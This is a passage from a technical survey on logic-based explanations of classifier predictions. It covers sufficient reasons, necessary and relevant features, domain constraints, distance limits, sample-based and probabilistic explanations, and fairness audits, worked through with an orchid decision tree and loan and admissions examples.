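Marques-Silva and his co-authors estimate the repaired Shapley value with a tool called nuSHAP. It draws random orderings of the features and records how often adding each feature to the ones before it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. An irrelevant feature never does this, so its estimate is exactly zero no matter how many orderings the tool draws. A relevant feature may also get zero if the tool draws none of the orderings in which it does.

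Each ordering requires many sufficiency checks, which would take far too long for a large neural network. For complex models, nuSHAP therefore checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A set passes if every sampled input that agrees with the instance on that set gets the same prediction as the instance. Each check takes time proportional to the number of features times the number of sampled inputs.

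Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, giving nuSHAP the samples SHAP had used. They scored agreement between the tools' top five features from 0 to 1, with more weight on the highest ranks. Average agreement was 0.84 for iris flowers, about a third for census incomes and zero for handwritten digits. They see "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is too strong for the iris data, although some agreement is likely with only four features. The comparison also doesn't separate differences between the definitions from errors in both estimates. nuSHAP was faster on the digits, taking 49 seconds per digit compared with 281 for SHAP.

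Scores based on full explanations of the model can take far longer to compute than SHAP scores. For boosted trees trained on a dataset of vehicles, the weighted contrastive score took an average of 493 seconds per prediction, compared with a thousandth of a second for SHAP.

In exchange for speed, nuSHAP gives a guarantee that applies to the sample and not to the model. For example, if every rejected plant in the sample is fragrant, the accepted plant $(0,1,1,1)$, which is not fragrant, differs from all of them on feature 1. The set $\{1\}$ then passes the check as a sufficient set, and feature 1 gets a positive score, although it is irrelevant for the tree. If instead the sample contains only sympodial plants, feature 4 is never critical and scores zero, although it is necessary.

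## How the set of allowed inputs changes the answer

A set of features is sufficient if every input that shares the instance's values on those features gets the same prediction. The inputs considered are usually all combinations of feature values, including ones that never occur, such as a pregnant man or a tic-tac-toe square with both an X and an O in it. Narrowing the input space changes the sufficient reasons, and can make a necessary feature irrelevant or make a feature relevant even though the model never reads it.

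### Three constraints on the orchid tree

The table shows what happens to the plant $(1,1,1,1)$ under three constraints, each applied separately. In the last row, every plant also has a fifth feature that the tree doesn't use.

| Constraint | Sufficient reasons | Necessary | Relevant | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | {1,4}, {2,3,4} | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {4}, {1,2}, {1,3} |
| $x_1=1$ forces $x_4=1$ | {1}, {2,3,4} | none | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} |
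| $x_2=1$ forces $x_1=1$ | {1,4}, {2,4} | 4 | 1, 2, 4 | {4}, {1,2} |
| $x_5$ always equals $x_1$ | {1,4}, {4,5}, {2,3,4} | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | {4}, {1,2,5}, {1,3,5} |

If all fragrant orchids are sympodial, fragrance alone guarantees the prediction. Feature 4 is no longer necessary, because the only input that made it necessary, $(1,1,1,0)$, cannot exist. If all orchids with one or two leaves are fragrant, flower size becomes irrelevant, because it mattered only for plants with one or two leaves and no fragrance. In the last row, $x_5=1$ implies that the plant is fragrant, so feature 5 can replace feature 1. Under constraints, a relevant feature is therefore one whose value helps guarantee the prediction, whether or not the model uses it.

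The single-change theorem still holds if one counts only changes that lead to an allowed input. A constraint can therefore remove necessary features but never add any. It can add or remove relevant features. The duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations also holds, since its proof works for any set of inputs that contains the instance.

### Extra reasons and the coverage test

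Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, treat a yes/no classifier $f$ as undefined on impossible inputs. If the formula $C$ describes the possible ones, the reasons for a positive prediction are exactly the ordinary sufficient reasons of

$$C\rightarrow f,$$

which is true when $f$ accepts the input or the input is impossible. Existing software can therefore find them, and for common representations, such as ordered decision diagrams, building the new formula takes only polynomial time. Counting impossible inputs as rejected, with the formula $C\wedge f$, may look just as natural but gives much worse results. When $x_5$ copies $x_1$, the plant with all five features equal to 1 would then have the single reason $\{1,4,5\}$, and the unused feature 5 would be necessary.

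Gorji and Rubin prove that every reason found without the constraint contains a reason found with it, so the shortest reason never gets longer, but the number of reasons can rise. An earlier version of their work, *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021), includes a tree that predicts the winner from a tic-tac-toe board. One board with three X's in the top row had 8 sufficient reasons. Ruling out squares with both symbols raised this to 11, and requiring the players to have taken turns raised it to 46. One of the 46 includes no squares from the winning row, only three empty squares and an O in a corner. In a legal game, these are enough to guarantee the prediction that X has won.

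Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, regard many such reasons as superfluous. In their most extreme example, the classifier outputs the value of feature $n$, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ of the others are 1. When $n=41$ and every feature is 1, any 20 of the other 40 features guarantee the prediction, which gives 137,846,528,820 sufficient reasons in addition to $\{41\}$. All 41 features are therefore relevant and none is necessary, even though the classifier uses only feature 41.

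Cooper and Amgoud address this by comparing what the reasons cover. The coverage of a set of features is the set of allowed inputs that share the instance's values on those features. They discard a sufficient set if another sufficient set covers all the same inputs and at least one more. In the 41-feature example, only $\{41\}$ remains. In the orchid example where $x_2=1$ forces $x_1=1$, $\{2,4\}$ covers two plants and $\{1,4\}$ covers those two and two others, so only $\{1,4\}$ remains.

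The test can keep a reason that uses an unread feature. When $x_5$ always equals $x_1$, $\{1,4\}$ and $\{4,5\}$ cover the same plants, so the test keeps both. A stricter version keeps one arbitrarily chosen reason from each group with equal coverage. If it keeps $\{4,5\}$, feature 1 becomes irrelevant and the unread feature 5 stays relevant.

Gorji and Rubin considered requiring the widest coverage but decided against it because it can eliminate shorter reasons. Their other case study is a tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. For one patient, a reason with three conditions includes being in age group 1, the youngest of seven. Another reason replaces that condition with two, not being in group 6 and not being in group 7. The longer reason covers more patients, so the coverage test would discard the shorter one. The longer reason is better for finding out what the model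 responds to, because it shows that the model doesn't single out group 1. A patient who only wants a short guarantee may prefer the three-condition reason.

The quick tests also fail after filtering by coverage. When only $\{1,4\}$ remains, feature 1 is in every remaining reason, but no allowed change to $x_1$ alone alters the prediction, because $(0,1,1,1)$ is impossible. Feature 2 is in no remaining reason, but it is still in the contrastive explanation $\{1,2\}$.

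The filter is also computationally hard to apply. For an arbitrary classifier that is easy to evaluate, checking whether a set is sufficient under constraints is coNP-complete. Cooper and Amgoud prove that checking whether a sufficient set also passes the coverage test is $\Pi_2^P$-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Finding a set that passes takes at most one such check per feature, and making it minimal takes up to two ordinary solver calls per feature.

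### Where constraints come from, and their cost for trees

Some constraints follow from the meaning of the features, and others have to be found. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) extracts if-then rules that hold without exception in the training data. In its example, a model predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000. For one married man, the only sufficient reason consists of education, marital status, occupation and family relationship. The rule that every husband is married makes marital status superfluous.

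A second rule from the same data is that a married man is a husband. Education, marital status, occupation and sex are then also sufficient. Sex, which was irrelevant, becomes relevant if at least one married woman with the same education and occupation gets the other prediction. Someone auditing the model for discrimination could therefore get opposite answers with and without the rule.

A rule without exceptions in the training data may still fail for the next applicant, and any reason that depends on it then fails too. Yu and colleagues address this by reporting which rules each explanation used, so a person can reject the doubtful ones. *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025) uses mined rules to improve and explain the predictions of trees and forests.

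For decision trees, the extra computation depends on the form of the rules. Without rules, each path to the other class yields at most one contrastive explanation, and this stays true if every rule links only two conditions. A change that a path requires may force other changes, but there is never a choice about which ones. For example, when $x_5$ copies $x_1$, a path that requires $x_1=0$ and $x_2=0$ also forces $x_5=0$, so the contrastive explanation $\{1,2\}$ becomes $\{1,2,5\}$. A rule such as "$a$ and $b$ together imply $c$" leaves a choice, because making $c$ false requires changing $a$ or $b$. With $k$ such rules, one path can yield $2^k$ contrastive explanations.

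*Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) shows that listing all contrastive explanations takes polynomial time when each rule about the allowed inputs links two conditions. With rules like "$a$ and $b$ imply $c$", listing them all can take exponential time, although finding a single sufficient reason is still easy. With arbitrary rules, finding even one sufficient reason is NP-hard.

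### Considering only inputs near the instance

Another way to narrow the input space is to allow only inputs within some distance of the instance. For yes/no features, the natural choice is the Hamming distance, the number of features that differ. The table shows the effect on the rejected plant $(0,0,0,0)$.

| Changes allowed | Contrastive explanations | Sufficient reasons | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
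| at most 1 | none | the empty set | none |
| at most 2 | {1,4} | {1}, {4} | 1, 4 |
| at most 3 | {1,4}, {2,3,4} | {4}, {1,2}, {1,3} | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

No single change makes the plant a Cattleya, so with a limit of one change, the prediction is guaranteed without fixing any features. With a limit of two, only fragrance and growth can affect the prediction. A limit of $k$ changes keeps only the contrastive explanations with at most $k$ features, so raising the limit can add relevant features but never remove them. The necessary features are the same for any limit of at least one, because the test for them changes one feature at a time.

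For real-valued features, the limit usually applies to how far the values move, and this kind of limit also affects which features are necessary. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives the example of a classifier with three real-valued features that outputs 1 if $0<x_1<2$ and $4x_1\geq x_2+x_3$. At $(1,1,1)$, with no limit, all three features are necessary. If the absolute changes in the three features can total at most 1, $\{1\}$ is the only sufficient reason, and features 2 and 3 are irrelevant. They stay irrelevant for limits up to 2 and are necessary for any larger limit.

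Raising this kind of limit can also make a relevant feature irrelevant. Suppose the instance is $(1,1)$ and only two inputs get the other class, $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$. If each feature may move by at most 0.5, changing the class requires changing both features, so both are relevant. If each may move by up to 1, changing feature 1 alone is enough, so feature 2 is irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva state that the number of sufficient reasons never falls as the distance grows, but a similar example in their paper has two reasons at distance 0.5 and one at distance 1.

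Distance limits are attractive mainly because they allow the use of existing tools for adversarial examples, which are inputs close to the instance that get a different class. Researchers have spent years developing tools that find such inputs or prove that none exist. A set of features is sufficient within the limit if no adversarial example exists when those features are fixed, and these tools can check that. The deletion procedure takes one such query per feature, and so does finding all the necessary features. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes the connection explicit for Hamming distance, where the features that differ in a nearest adversarial example form a smallest contrastive explanation.

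Huang and Marques-Silva tested the approach on 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. Earlier exact methods had handled about 20 units. The networks have only five inputs, so each explanation took five queries, each limited to 80 minutes. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes the approach as giving up global validity in order to scale. Later work on neural networks, such as *FAME* (2026), uses the same limited definition.

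Limiting the distance also changes what a reason explains. A distance-limited reason identifies features that, when held fixed, prevent small changes to the other features from changing the prediction. When the prediction is already robust to such changes, as at $(0,0,0,0)$ with one change allowed, no features need to be fixed, so the reason is empty and doesn't explain why the tree rejected the plant.

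### Explanations from a sample

The input space can also be restricted to a finite sample of inputs whose classes are known. Relevance and necessity are then easy to test for any model, without access to its internals. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) in effect applies the method for decision trees to rows of the sample instead of paths. For each row with a different class from the instance, it finds the set of features on which the two differ. Deleting every set that contains another leaves the contrastive explanations, which are enough to determine both the relevant and the necessary features.

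With $m$ features and $n$ rows, comparing every pair of sets takes time of order $mn^2$. If no row of another class has the same values as the instance, finding only the necessary features takes time of order $mn$, because one pass can pick out the rows of another class that differ from the instance in a single feature.

In the paper's example, the instance is $(1,1,1,1)$ with class 1, and the sample has four rows of class 0.

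| Row of class 0 | Differs from the instance on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0,0) | {1,2,3,4} | deleted |
| (0,0,1,0) | {1,2,4} | deleted |
| (0,0,1,1) | {1,2} | remains |
| (0,1,1,0) | {1,4} | remains |

With the original sample of seven inputs, the sufficient reasons are $\{1\}$ and $\{2,4\}$, so features 1, 2 and 4 are relevant and none is necessary. The paper then adds the nine missing inputs. The contrastive explanations become $\{2\}$ and $\{1,4\}$, and the sufficient reasons become $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. Feature 2 is now necessary, and feature 1 is no longer sufficient by itself.

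Adding rows to the sample can overturn some findings but not others. If a row of another class differs from the instance only in feature $t$, then $t$ is necessary, and no new row can change that. If the sample contains the model's own outputs, $t$ is also necessary for the model. A finding that a feature is not necessary, or that a set is sufficient, depends on the sample containing no counterexample, so a new row can overturn it. Findings about relevance can change in either direction, because a new row can introduce a contrastive explanation or make an existing one superfluous.

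Cooper and Amgoud, who had introduced sample-based reasons earlier, use animals to illustrate another guarantee that these reasons lose. A mouse may be classed as a mammal because it feeds its young on milk, and an eagle as a non-mammal because it lays eggs. Both reasons can hold in a sample with no platypus, although a platypus does both. Reasons that hold over the full input space cannot conflict in this way, because no input can satisfy two sets of feature values that guarantee different classes.

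Marques-Silva and colleagues ran their algorithms on ten instances from each of 30 datasets, which had 10 to 250 features and 1,000 to over a million rows. Once the contrastive explanations were known, finding the relevant and necessary features took at most 1.12 seconds. Computing the contrastive explanations took much longer: more than 250 seconds on seven datasets and nearly nine hours on the slowest.

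These experiments explained the classes recorded in the datasets, not the predictions of a trained model, and the two kinds of explanation can differ. A decision tree trained on the seven-row sample in the example tests only feature 1, so for that tree feature 1 is necessary and the others are irrelevant. The sample alone gives three relevant features and no necessary one.

The experiments also treated two values as different unless they were exactly equal, and some of the datasets had real-valued features. If no other row has an applicant's exact income, every row of another class differs from the applicant on income, so income alone is a sufficient reason. A unique customer number would also be a sufficient reason. Grouping values into ranges beforehand avoids the problem, but the answer then depends on which ranges are chosen.

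### Sets that only make the prediction likely

Constraints, distance limits and samples all keep the demand that no allowed input may get another class. Probabilistic explanations drop it. Given a probability distribution over inputs $\mathbf{z}$ and a threshold $\delta$, a set $S$ passes if

$$P\big(\kappa(\mathbf{z})=\kappa(\mathbf{v})\mid z_i=v_i\text{ for all }i\in S\big)\geq\delta .$$

When the features have finitely many values and every input is possible, setting $\delta=1$ gives ordinary sufficiency. A lower threshold is meant to give people explanations short enough to use. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe a loan approval that takes six conditions to guarantee, though two of them, on income and debt, might leave only a 2% chance of a different decision.

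A serious side effect of the relaxation is that adding a feature to a set can make the set fail. This happens, for example, with the accepted plant $(0,1,1,1)$ when all sixteen plants are equally likely and $\delta=0.6$.

| Fixed features | Probability of "Cattleya" | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| {4} | 5/8 | yes |
| {1,4} | 1/4 | no |
| {1,3,4} | 1/2 | no |
| {2,3,4} | 1 | yes |
| {1,2,3,4} | 1 | yes |

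Every set without feature 4 has a probability of at most 1/2, so $\{4\}$ is the only minimal set that passes. By the usual definitions, feature 4 is necessary and the other three are irrelevant.

Both tests give the wrong answer for feature 2. The single-change test marks it as necessary, because changing $x_2$ alone makes the tree reject the plant. The witness test marks it as relevant, because the set of all four features is sufficient and $\{1,3,4\}$ is not. Ordinarily that would prove relevance, but the proof relies on every set that contains a sufficient set also being sufficient, and here $\{1,3,4\}$ is not sufficient although it contains the sufficient set $\{4\}$.

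The deletion procedure also fails. If it checks the features in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, it keeps features 2, 3 and 4, because dropping any one of them from the full set lowers the probability to 1/2. It then drops feature 1 and returns $\{2,3,4\}$, even though it could now drop features 2 and 3 as well.

According to Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Arenas and others proved in 2022 that finding a minimal set of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, settle for sets from which no single feature can go, though several together might. They can find these in polynomial time for trees, and in their experiments the sets were usually minimal in the full sense as well. (They call any set that passes the threshold a "relevant set", which is not the same as a set of relevant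 features.)

The answer also depends on the distribution. If only one plant in ten is fragrant and everything else stays the same, fixing feature 4 gives a probability of just 0.325. The only minimal set is then $\{2,3,4\}$, so features 2 and 3 go from irrelevant to necessary.

Koriche and colleagues use a family of distributions that works like a soft distance limit. The probability of an input is proportional to $e^{-\sigma d}$, where $d$ is the number of features on which it differs from the instance. With $\sigma=0$ all inputs are equally likely, and larger values give more weight to inputs close to the instance. For the rejected plant $(0,0,0,0)$ and $\sigma=2$, each feature has about a 12% chance of changing, and the tree still rejects 98.4% of the resulting plants. The empty set therefore meets a 95% threshold and no feature is relevant, as with a strict limit of one change.

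### Attributes and yes/no conditions

One has to decide what counts as a feature before asking whether it is relevant. A tree may use an applicant's income in several conditions, such as "at least $30,000" and "at least $40,000". The feature can be either income itself or each of these conditions.

In the PyXAI developers' medication example, vaccination was relevant when the features were conditions but not when they were attributes. Switching between the two can also change whether a feature is necessary. In an example from *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees*, the tree approves anyone who earns at least $40,000, and anyone who earns at least $30,000 and has repaid a loan. Alice earns $45,000 and has repaid an earlier loan. If the features are attributes, the only sufficient reason is her exact income, so income is necessary. If they are conditions, either "at least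 $40,000" or "at least $30,000" together with repayment is a sufficient reason, so no condition is necessary.

Conditions on one attribute constrain each other, since anyone who earns at least $40,000 also earns at least $30,000. If one treats these conditions as independent, a tree that tests "at least $30,000" first and refuses everyone below it appears to need that condition in every reason. A tree that tests "at least $40,000" first does not, although both trees make the same decision about every possible applicant. They differ only on impossible applicants, who earn at least $40,000 but less than $30,000. PyXAI's *Theories* explains how the library avoids such errors by encoding the links between conditions once the user specifies the feature types. Each link between thresholds involves only two conditions, so the tree algorithm for relevance remains fast.

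Even with the links in place, splitting an attribute can hide a prediction's dependence on it. Under the single-change theorem, a condition can be necessary only if it can change while all the others stay the same. At an income of $45,000, "at least $40,000" can change alone, but "at least $30,000" cannot. Among an attribute's thresholds, only the nearest one on each side of the instance's value can be necessary.

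Suppose a categorical attribute such as age is represented by seven yes/no conditions, one for each age group, and exactly one must be true. Changing a single condition would leave the patient in no age group or in two, so none of these conditions can be necessary. In the head-injury study by Gorji and Rubin, the patient's prediction had one reason with four conditions when they ignored this constraint, so all four were necessary. With the constraint there were eight reasons, because each of three attributes can appear in two ways, for instance as "pupil category 1" or as "neither category 2 nor category 3", and $2\times2\times2=8$. No condition is in all eight reasons, so none is necessary, but every reason uses age, motor response and pupils. Testing whether such an attribute is necessary requires changing its conditions together, by moving the patient from one category to another.

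## What each notion tells a user

Once someone has chosen which features and inputs to consider, the necessary features are those that could have overturned the prediction by changing alone, and the relevant features are those that could have been part of a minimal change that overturned it.

### Short lists and long lists

How much this helps depends on how long the two lists are. The best evidence is again the 90-dataset experiment by Audemard and colleagues. The table shows six of the twelve datasets they report in detail. As before, the number of conditions in the tree is an average and the other figures are medians.

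| Dataset | Conditions in the tree | Conditions in one sufficient reason | Necessary | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (incomes) | 2,975 | 16 | 7 | 263 |
| bank marketing | 1,433 | 14 | 3 | 247 |
| MNIST, digits 4 and 9 | 268 | 22 | 9 | 91 |
| farm-ads | 265 | 20 | 16 | 73 |
| contraceptive | 89 | 11 | 8 | 25 |
| compas | 46 | 6 | 3 | 16 |

In eleven of the twelve datasets, the median number of necessary conditions was between 3 and 9. Relevant conditions typically made up 9% to 41% of the conditions in the tree. Some predictions were far from typical, such as one in the farm-ads data with 92 necessary conditions.

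Most people could read a list of three to nine conditions. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory but can reason about only four or five that interact. Necessary features suit these limits better than a sufficient reason does. Each feature is informative by itself, because changing it alone could overturn the prediction. A typical sufficient reason for an income prediction has 16 conditions that guarantee the prediction only together, so a reader has to keep all of them in mind.

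However, the short list of necessary conditions can leave out most of what guarantees a prediction. In the farm-ads data, a typical reason has 20 conditions and a typical prediction has 16 necessary ones, so the necessary conditions are close to a full explanation. In the bank marketing data, the figures are 14 and 3. From those 3 alone, a user learns what could have overturned the prediction but little about what guaranteed it.

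The list of relevant features is mainly useful for showing which features are irrelevant. For a typical income prediction, about 2,700 of the tree's conditions are irrelevant. A program can use the list to decide which inputs to hold fixed in further tests, even if nobody reads it. A long list is easier to understand when the features form a picture. For the digit image with 6 necessary and 94 relevant pixels, Audemard and colleagues show the necessary pixels in a dark shade and the other relevant ones in a light shade, so a reader can quickly see which parts of the digit matter. A list of 263 conditions about someone's work, family and finances can't be shown this way.

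A user can also get both lists when there are too many sufficient reasons to generate them all. At least one income prediction has more than $10^{25}$, but the algorithm for the two lists doesn't need to count them.

Two choices in the experiment affect the length of the lists. The trees had no depth limit, and those for the income data averaged nearly 13,000 nodes. Smaller trees would probably give fewer relevant conditions. Audemard and colleagues also let all conditions vary independently, even two thresholds on the same number. Ruling out the impossible combinations might shorten the lists of necessary conditions and could raise or lower the number of relevant ones.

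### A person refused a loan

Someone who is refused a loan usually wants to know what would have led to an approval. If income is a necessary feature of the refusal, the model would have approved the application at some other income, with nothing else changed.

The name of the feature doesn't tell the applicant which income would have led to approval. A necessary feature is a contrastive explanation by itself, and the definition of such explanations in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) explicitly lets values change arbitrarily. The value that leads to approval may be higher or lower than the applicant's, and the applicant may never be able to reach it. A 60-year-old gains little from learning that the model would have approved them at 35. The lender can easily provide a value that leads to approval, because the test for necessity works by finding one. "The model would have approved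 you with an income of $40,000" is much more useful than "income was necessary".

Each necessary feature also tells the applicant about one change at a time. Changing two of them together can restore the original prediction. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 when

$$(x_1\wedge x_2\wedge x_3)\vee(\bar{x}_1\wedge\bar{x}_2\wedge x_3)$$

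is true, which means that $x_3=1$ and the first two features are equal. At $(1,1,1)$, all three features are necessary. Changing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone changes the output, but changing both leaves it at 1. Darwiche and Hirth prove that when a prediction survives a change to a necessary feature in this way, none of the old sufficient reasons still applies. Here the only reason for the new input is that $x_1=0$, $x_2=0$ and $x_3=1$. Two helpful changes cannot cancel in a monotonic model, where raising a feature never lowers the class, so an applicant to a lender with such a model can safely make both.

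If the refusal has no necessary feature, as with the rejected orchid $(0,0,0,0)$, the applicant needs a contrastive explanation with at least two features.

An irrelevant feature can still matter to a user who wants a different prediction. The loan tree approves anyone who earns at least $40,000, and anyone who earns at least $30,000 and has repaid a loan. It refuses an applicant who earns $25,000 and has never repaid one. With income and repayment as the two features, the only sufficient reason for the refusal is the income of $25,000, so repayment is irrelevant. But repaying a loan would lower the income this applicant needs from $40,000 to $30,000. Repayment is irrelevant only because a large enough rise in income would get the applicant approved without it, and the definition doesn't account for how hard each change is.

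Treating the tree's conditions as features solves this problem. The applicant can then get approved in two minimal ways, either by meeting both income conditions or by meeting the lower one and repaying a loan. Repayment is part of the second way, so it is relevant. A lender that wants to give useful advice should therefore explain refusals in terms of conditions, or list the combinations of values that would lead to approval.

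### A developer checking one prediction

A developer investigating a surprising prediction can use irrelevance to rule out possible causes. If a feature is irrelevant, removing it from any sufficient set leaves a set that is still sufficient, so the developer can leave it out of any account of what guarantees the prediction. Suppose a tree mistakes a 4 for a 9, and the pixels in one corner are all irrelevant. Then a stray mark in that corner is not part of any sufficient reason for the mistake.

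Necessity can point to faults in the model. Huang and colleagues motivate their work partly by asking whether a feature of no interest must appear in every explanation. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease from an X-ray and the scanner's serial number. If the serial number is necessary for a diagnosis, the same image from some other scanner would get a different result. The developer can check this by trying the other serial numbers, without access to the model's internals.

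These findings apply to one prediction at a time. In the orchid tree, fragrance is irrelevant at $(0,1,1,1)$ but necessary for 6 of the 16 possible plants, so deleting it from the model would change other predictions. Deleting a feature is safe only if it is irrelevant at every input. For a yes/no feature, this means that fixing it at 0 gives the same classifier as fixing it at 1. Capdevielle and Cifuentes use this connection to show that it is easy to check whether a feature is irrelevant at every input for decision trees and ordered decision diagrams, because it is easy to check whether two of these models are equivalent. For DNF formulas, deciding whether a feature is irrelevant at every input is coNP-complete.

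### An auditor and a protected attribute

An auditor may want to know whether a model relies on a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity. Examining a single decision can give one of three answers.

| The attribute is | For this decision | For the model |
|---|---|---|
| necessary | changing the attribute alone can alter it | the model uses the attribute |
| relevant but not necessary | changing the attribute alone cannot alter it | the model uses the attribute to decide some other case |
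| irrelevant | changing the attribute alone cannot alter it | the model may or may not use the attribute elsewhere |

The middle row follows from the earlier theorem that a feature is relevant for some prediction exactly when it is necessary for some prediction. Darwiche and Hirth proved a version for several protected attributes and illustrated it with a university admissions classifier. The classifier admits applicants with good grades if they passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected.

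Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. The classifier admits her for two sufficient reasons: grades with exam, and grades with hometown. It would admit her whatever her sex and hometown, so Darwiche and Hirth call this decision unbiased. But hometown is part of a sufficient reason, so good grades alone don't guarantee admission, and the classifier must reject some applicant who has them. One such applicant is Nancy, a woman who failed the exam and doesn't come from a rich hometown. If she did come from one, Lisa's second reason would apply to her and the classifier would admit her. The classifier therefore discriminates by hometown in Nancy's case, and the auditor could have inferred from Lisa's reasons alone that such a case exists.

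The same argument works for any sufficient reason that contains protected features. Auditors can therefore use relevance to detect a problem from a decision that is not itself biased. However, the test doesn't show how many people the problem affects. The other case may also be an input that never occurs, especially if the auditor has not ruled out impossible combinations of features.

### Several protected attributes at once

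Checking protected attributes one by one can miss bias in the decision itself. Bob has good grades, failed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. The same classifier admits him. His grades and sex together are one sufficient reason for that decision, and his grades and hometown together are another. Neither protected attribute is necessary, because either one is enough for someone with good grades. But changing both would give him the same features as Nancy, whom the classifier rejects.

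Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if some change to the protected features alone would alter it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason contains at least one protected feature, though not necessarily the same one. In the orchid example, suppose features 1 and 4 are protected. The rejected plant $(0,0,0,0)$ has the reasons $\{4\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. Each contains feature 1 or feature 4, so the decision is biased although it has no necessary feature. Changing both features gives $(1,0,0,1)$, which the tree accepts.

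The proof is that of the single-change theorem, with the whole set of protected features in place of a single feature.

An auditor can therefore test one decision by checking whether the unprotected features alone guarantee the prediction, without listing the reasons. With $k$ yes/no protected attributes, this takes at most $2^k-1$ further evaluations of the model. For three attributes, that is at most seven changed inputs, which is easy even for a large neural network. Testing whether a single attribute is relevant can be much harder, since it may require a search through combinations of all the other features.

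*Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) uses such reasons to define two kinds of fairness. A decision is existentially fair if at least one reason for it contains no protected feature, and universally fair if none of its reasons contains a protected feature. Lisa's admission is existentially fair but not universally fair. When no constraint links protected features with unprotected ones, the two standards are equivalent for a classifier as a whole. If all its decisions are existentially fair, they are all universally fair too, and changing protected features never alters an outcome.

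When constraints do link the two kinds of feature, changing only the protected ones can fail to reveal discrimination. Suppose the law allows only women to take a three-month parental leave, and a classifier denies all women a bonus. If a woman has taken this leave, no possible person differs from her only in sex, so the auditor has nobody to compare her with and the usual test finds no bias. The refusal has two sufficient reasons, her sex and her leave, because the leave implies that she is a woman. Cooper and Bousdira apply the coverage test, which leaves her sex as the only reason, and class the decision as unfair.

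Ignoring constraints can also cause false alarms. In another example, a dataset has separate yes/no columns for "male" and "female", and a classifier gives a bonus to anyone who has met their goals and has a 1 in either column. Changing "male" to 0 for a man who met his goals removes the bonus. But the changed record describes an employee who is neither male nor female, which the dataset's constraints rule out. Every possible employee has a 1 in at least one of the two columns, so the bonus depends only on the goals.

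The stricter definitions are harder to check. Deciding whether possible changes to protected features ever alter an outcome is coNP-complete, so satisfiability solvers can be used for it. For the definitions based on reasons, Cooper and Bousdira show only that the problems lie no higher than the third or fourth level of the polynomial hierarchy. They leave open whether testing the fairness of a single decision is as hard as their upper bound allows.

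Even a model that never uses a protected attribute may treat groups differently on average. For example, a lender's model that considers only income will approve fewer people from a poorer group. Raskutti and colleagues sort fairness standards by the sense in which each requires the protected attribute to be irrelevant. Demographic parity requires statistical irrelevance, so predictions must be unrelated to group membership. Individual fairness concerns how the model behaves around one input, and counterfactual fairness concerns the effects of intervening on the attribute. Tests based on sufficient reasons are closest to individual fairness, so an auditor who needs to know groups' approval rates has to measure them separately.

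### What "necessary" does not mean

A feature can be necessary for one prediction without being required for the whole class, which is one of several ways the word "necessary" can mislead users. The plant $(0,1,1,1)$ needs its one or two leaves to count as a Cattleya, because it has no fragrance. The plant $(1,0,0,1)$ does not have one or two leaves, but the tree still classifies it as a Cattleya because it is fragrant and sympodial. Likewise, an applicant whose good grades were necessary for admission cannot conclude that the university admits only people with good grades.

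Another mistake is to read a necessary feature as a cause in the world. The test shows only how the model responds when a value in its input changes. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has diabetes, and the patient's use of diabetes medication is a necessary feature. Deleting the medication from the record would change the prediction, but stopping the medication would not cure the patient. Even if an applicant's income is necessary for a refusal, the model could refuse them again after they take a better-paid job, because the new job may also change other features, such as length of employment.

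A necessary feature need not be good evidence either. The contraceptive trees in the experiment by Audemard and colleagues classified only about 50% of test cases correctly, yet their predictions had a median of 8 necessary conditions. These conditions show what the predictions depend on, whether or not the predictions are correct.

Being necessary for one prediction does not show that a feature is important in general, though people may also assume it does. At $(0,1,1,1)$, features 2, 3 and 4 are all necessary, and that result does not rank them. Feature 4 ranks first on the "usefulness" score of Capdevielle and Cifuentes, which counts the inputs at which each feature is necessary. The score covers the whole model, so it is a better guide to general importance than any single prediction.

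The new score's ranking of features was compared with one based on SHAP scores averaged over the training data, using 20 decision trees for each of three datasets. The two rankings shared an average of 3 of their top three features for house prices, 2.7 for bicycle rentals and 2.85 for incomes. They always agreed on the top feature for house prices and bicycle rentals but never for incomes, where SHAP ranked family relationship first and the new score ranked capital gain first. One likely cause is that the new score treats every possible input as equally common. Most people in the income data report no capital gain, but the score gives just as much weight to the ranges that few people reach.

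The ranking also depends on how finely the data divides each feature. When Capdevielle and Cifuentes divided the house-price features into only three ranges each, average household occupancy came second. They suggest that the ranges for latitude and longitude were too coarse to identify wealthy neighbourhoods. With more ranges, location rose in the ranking. The agreement with SHAP therefore modestly supports the score as a summary of these trees, but it is not evidence that either ranking shows what drives house prices.

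### Studies with human subjects

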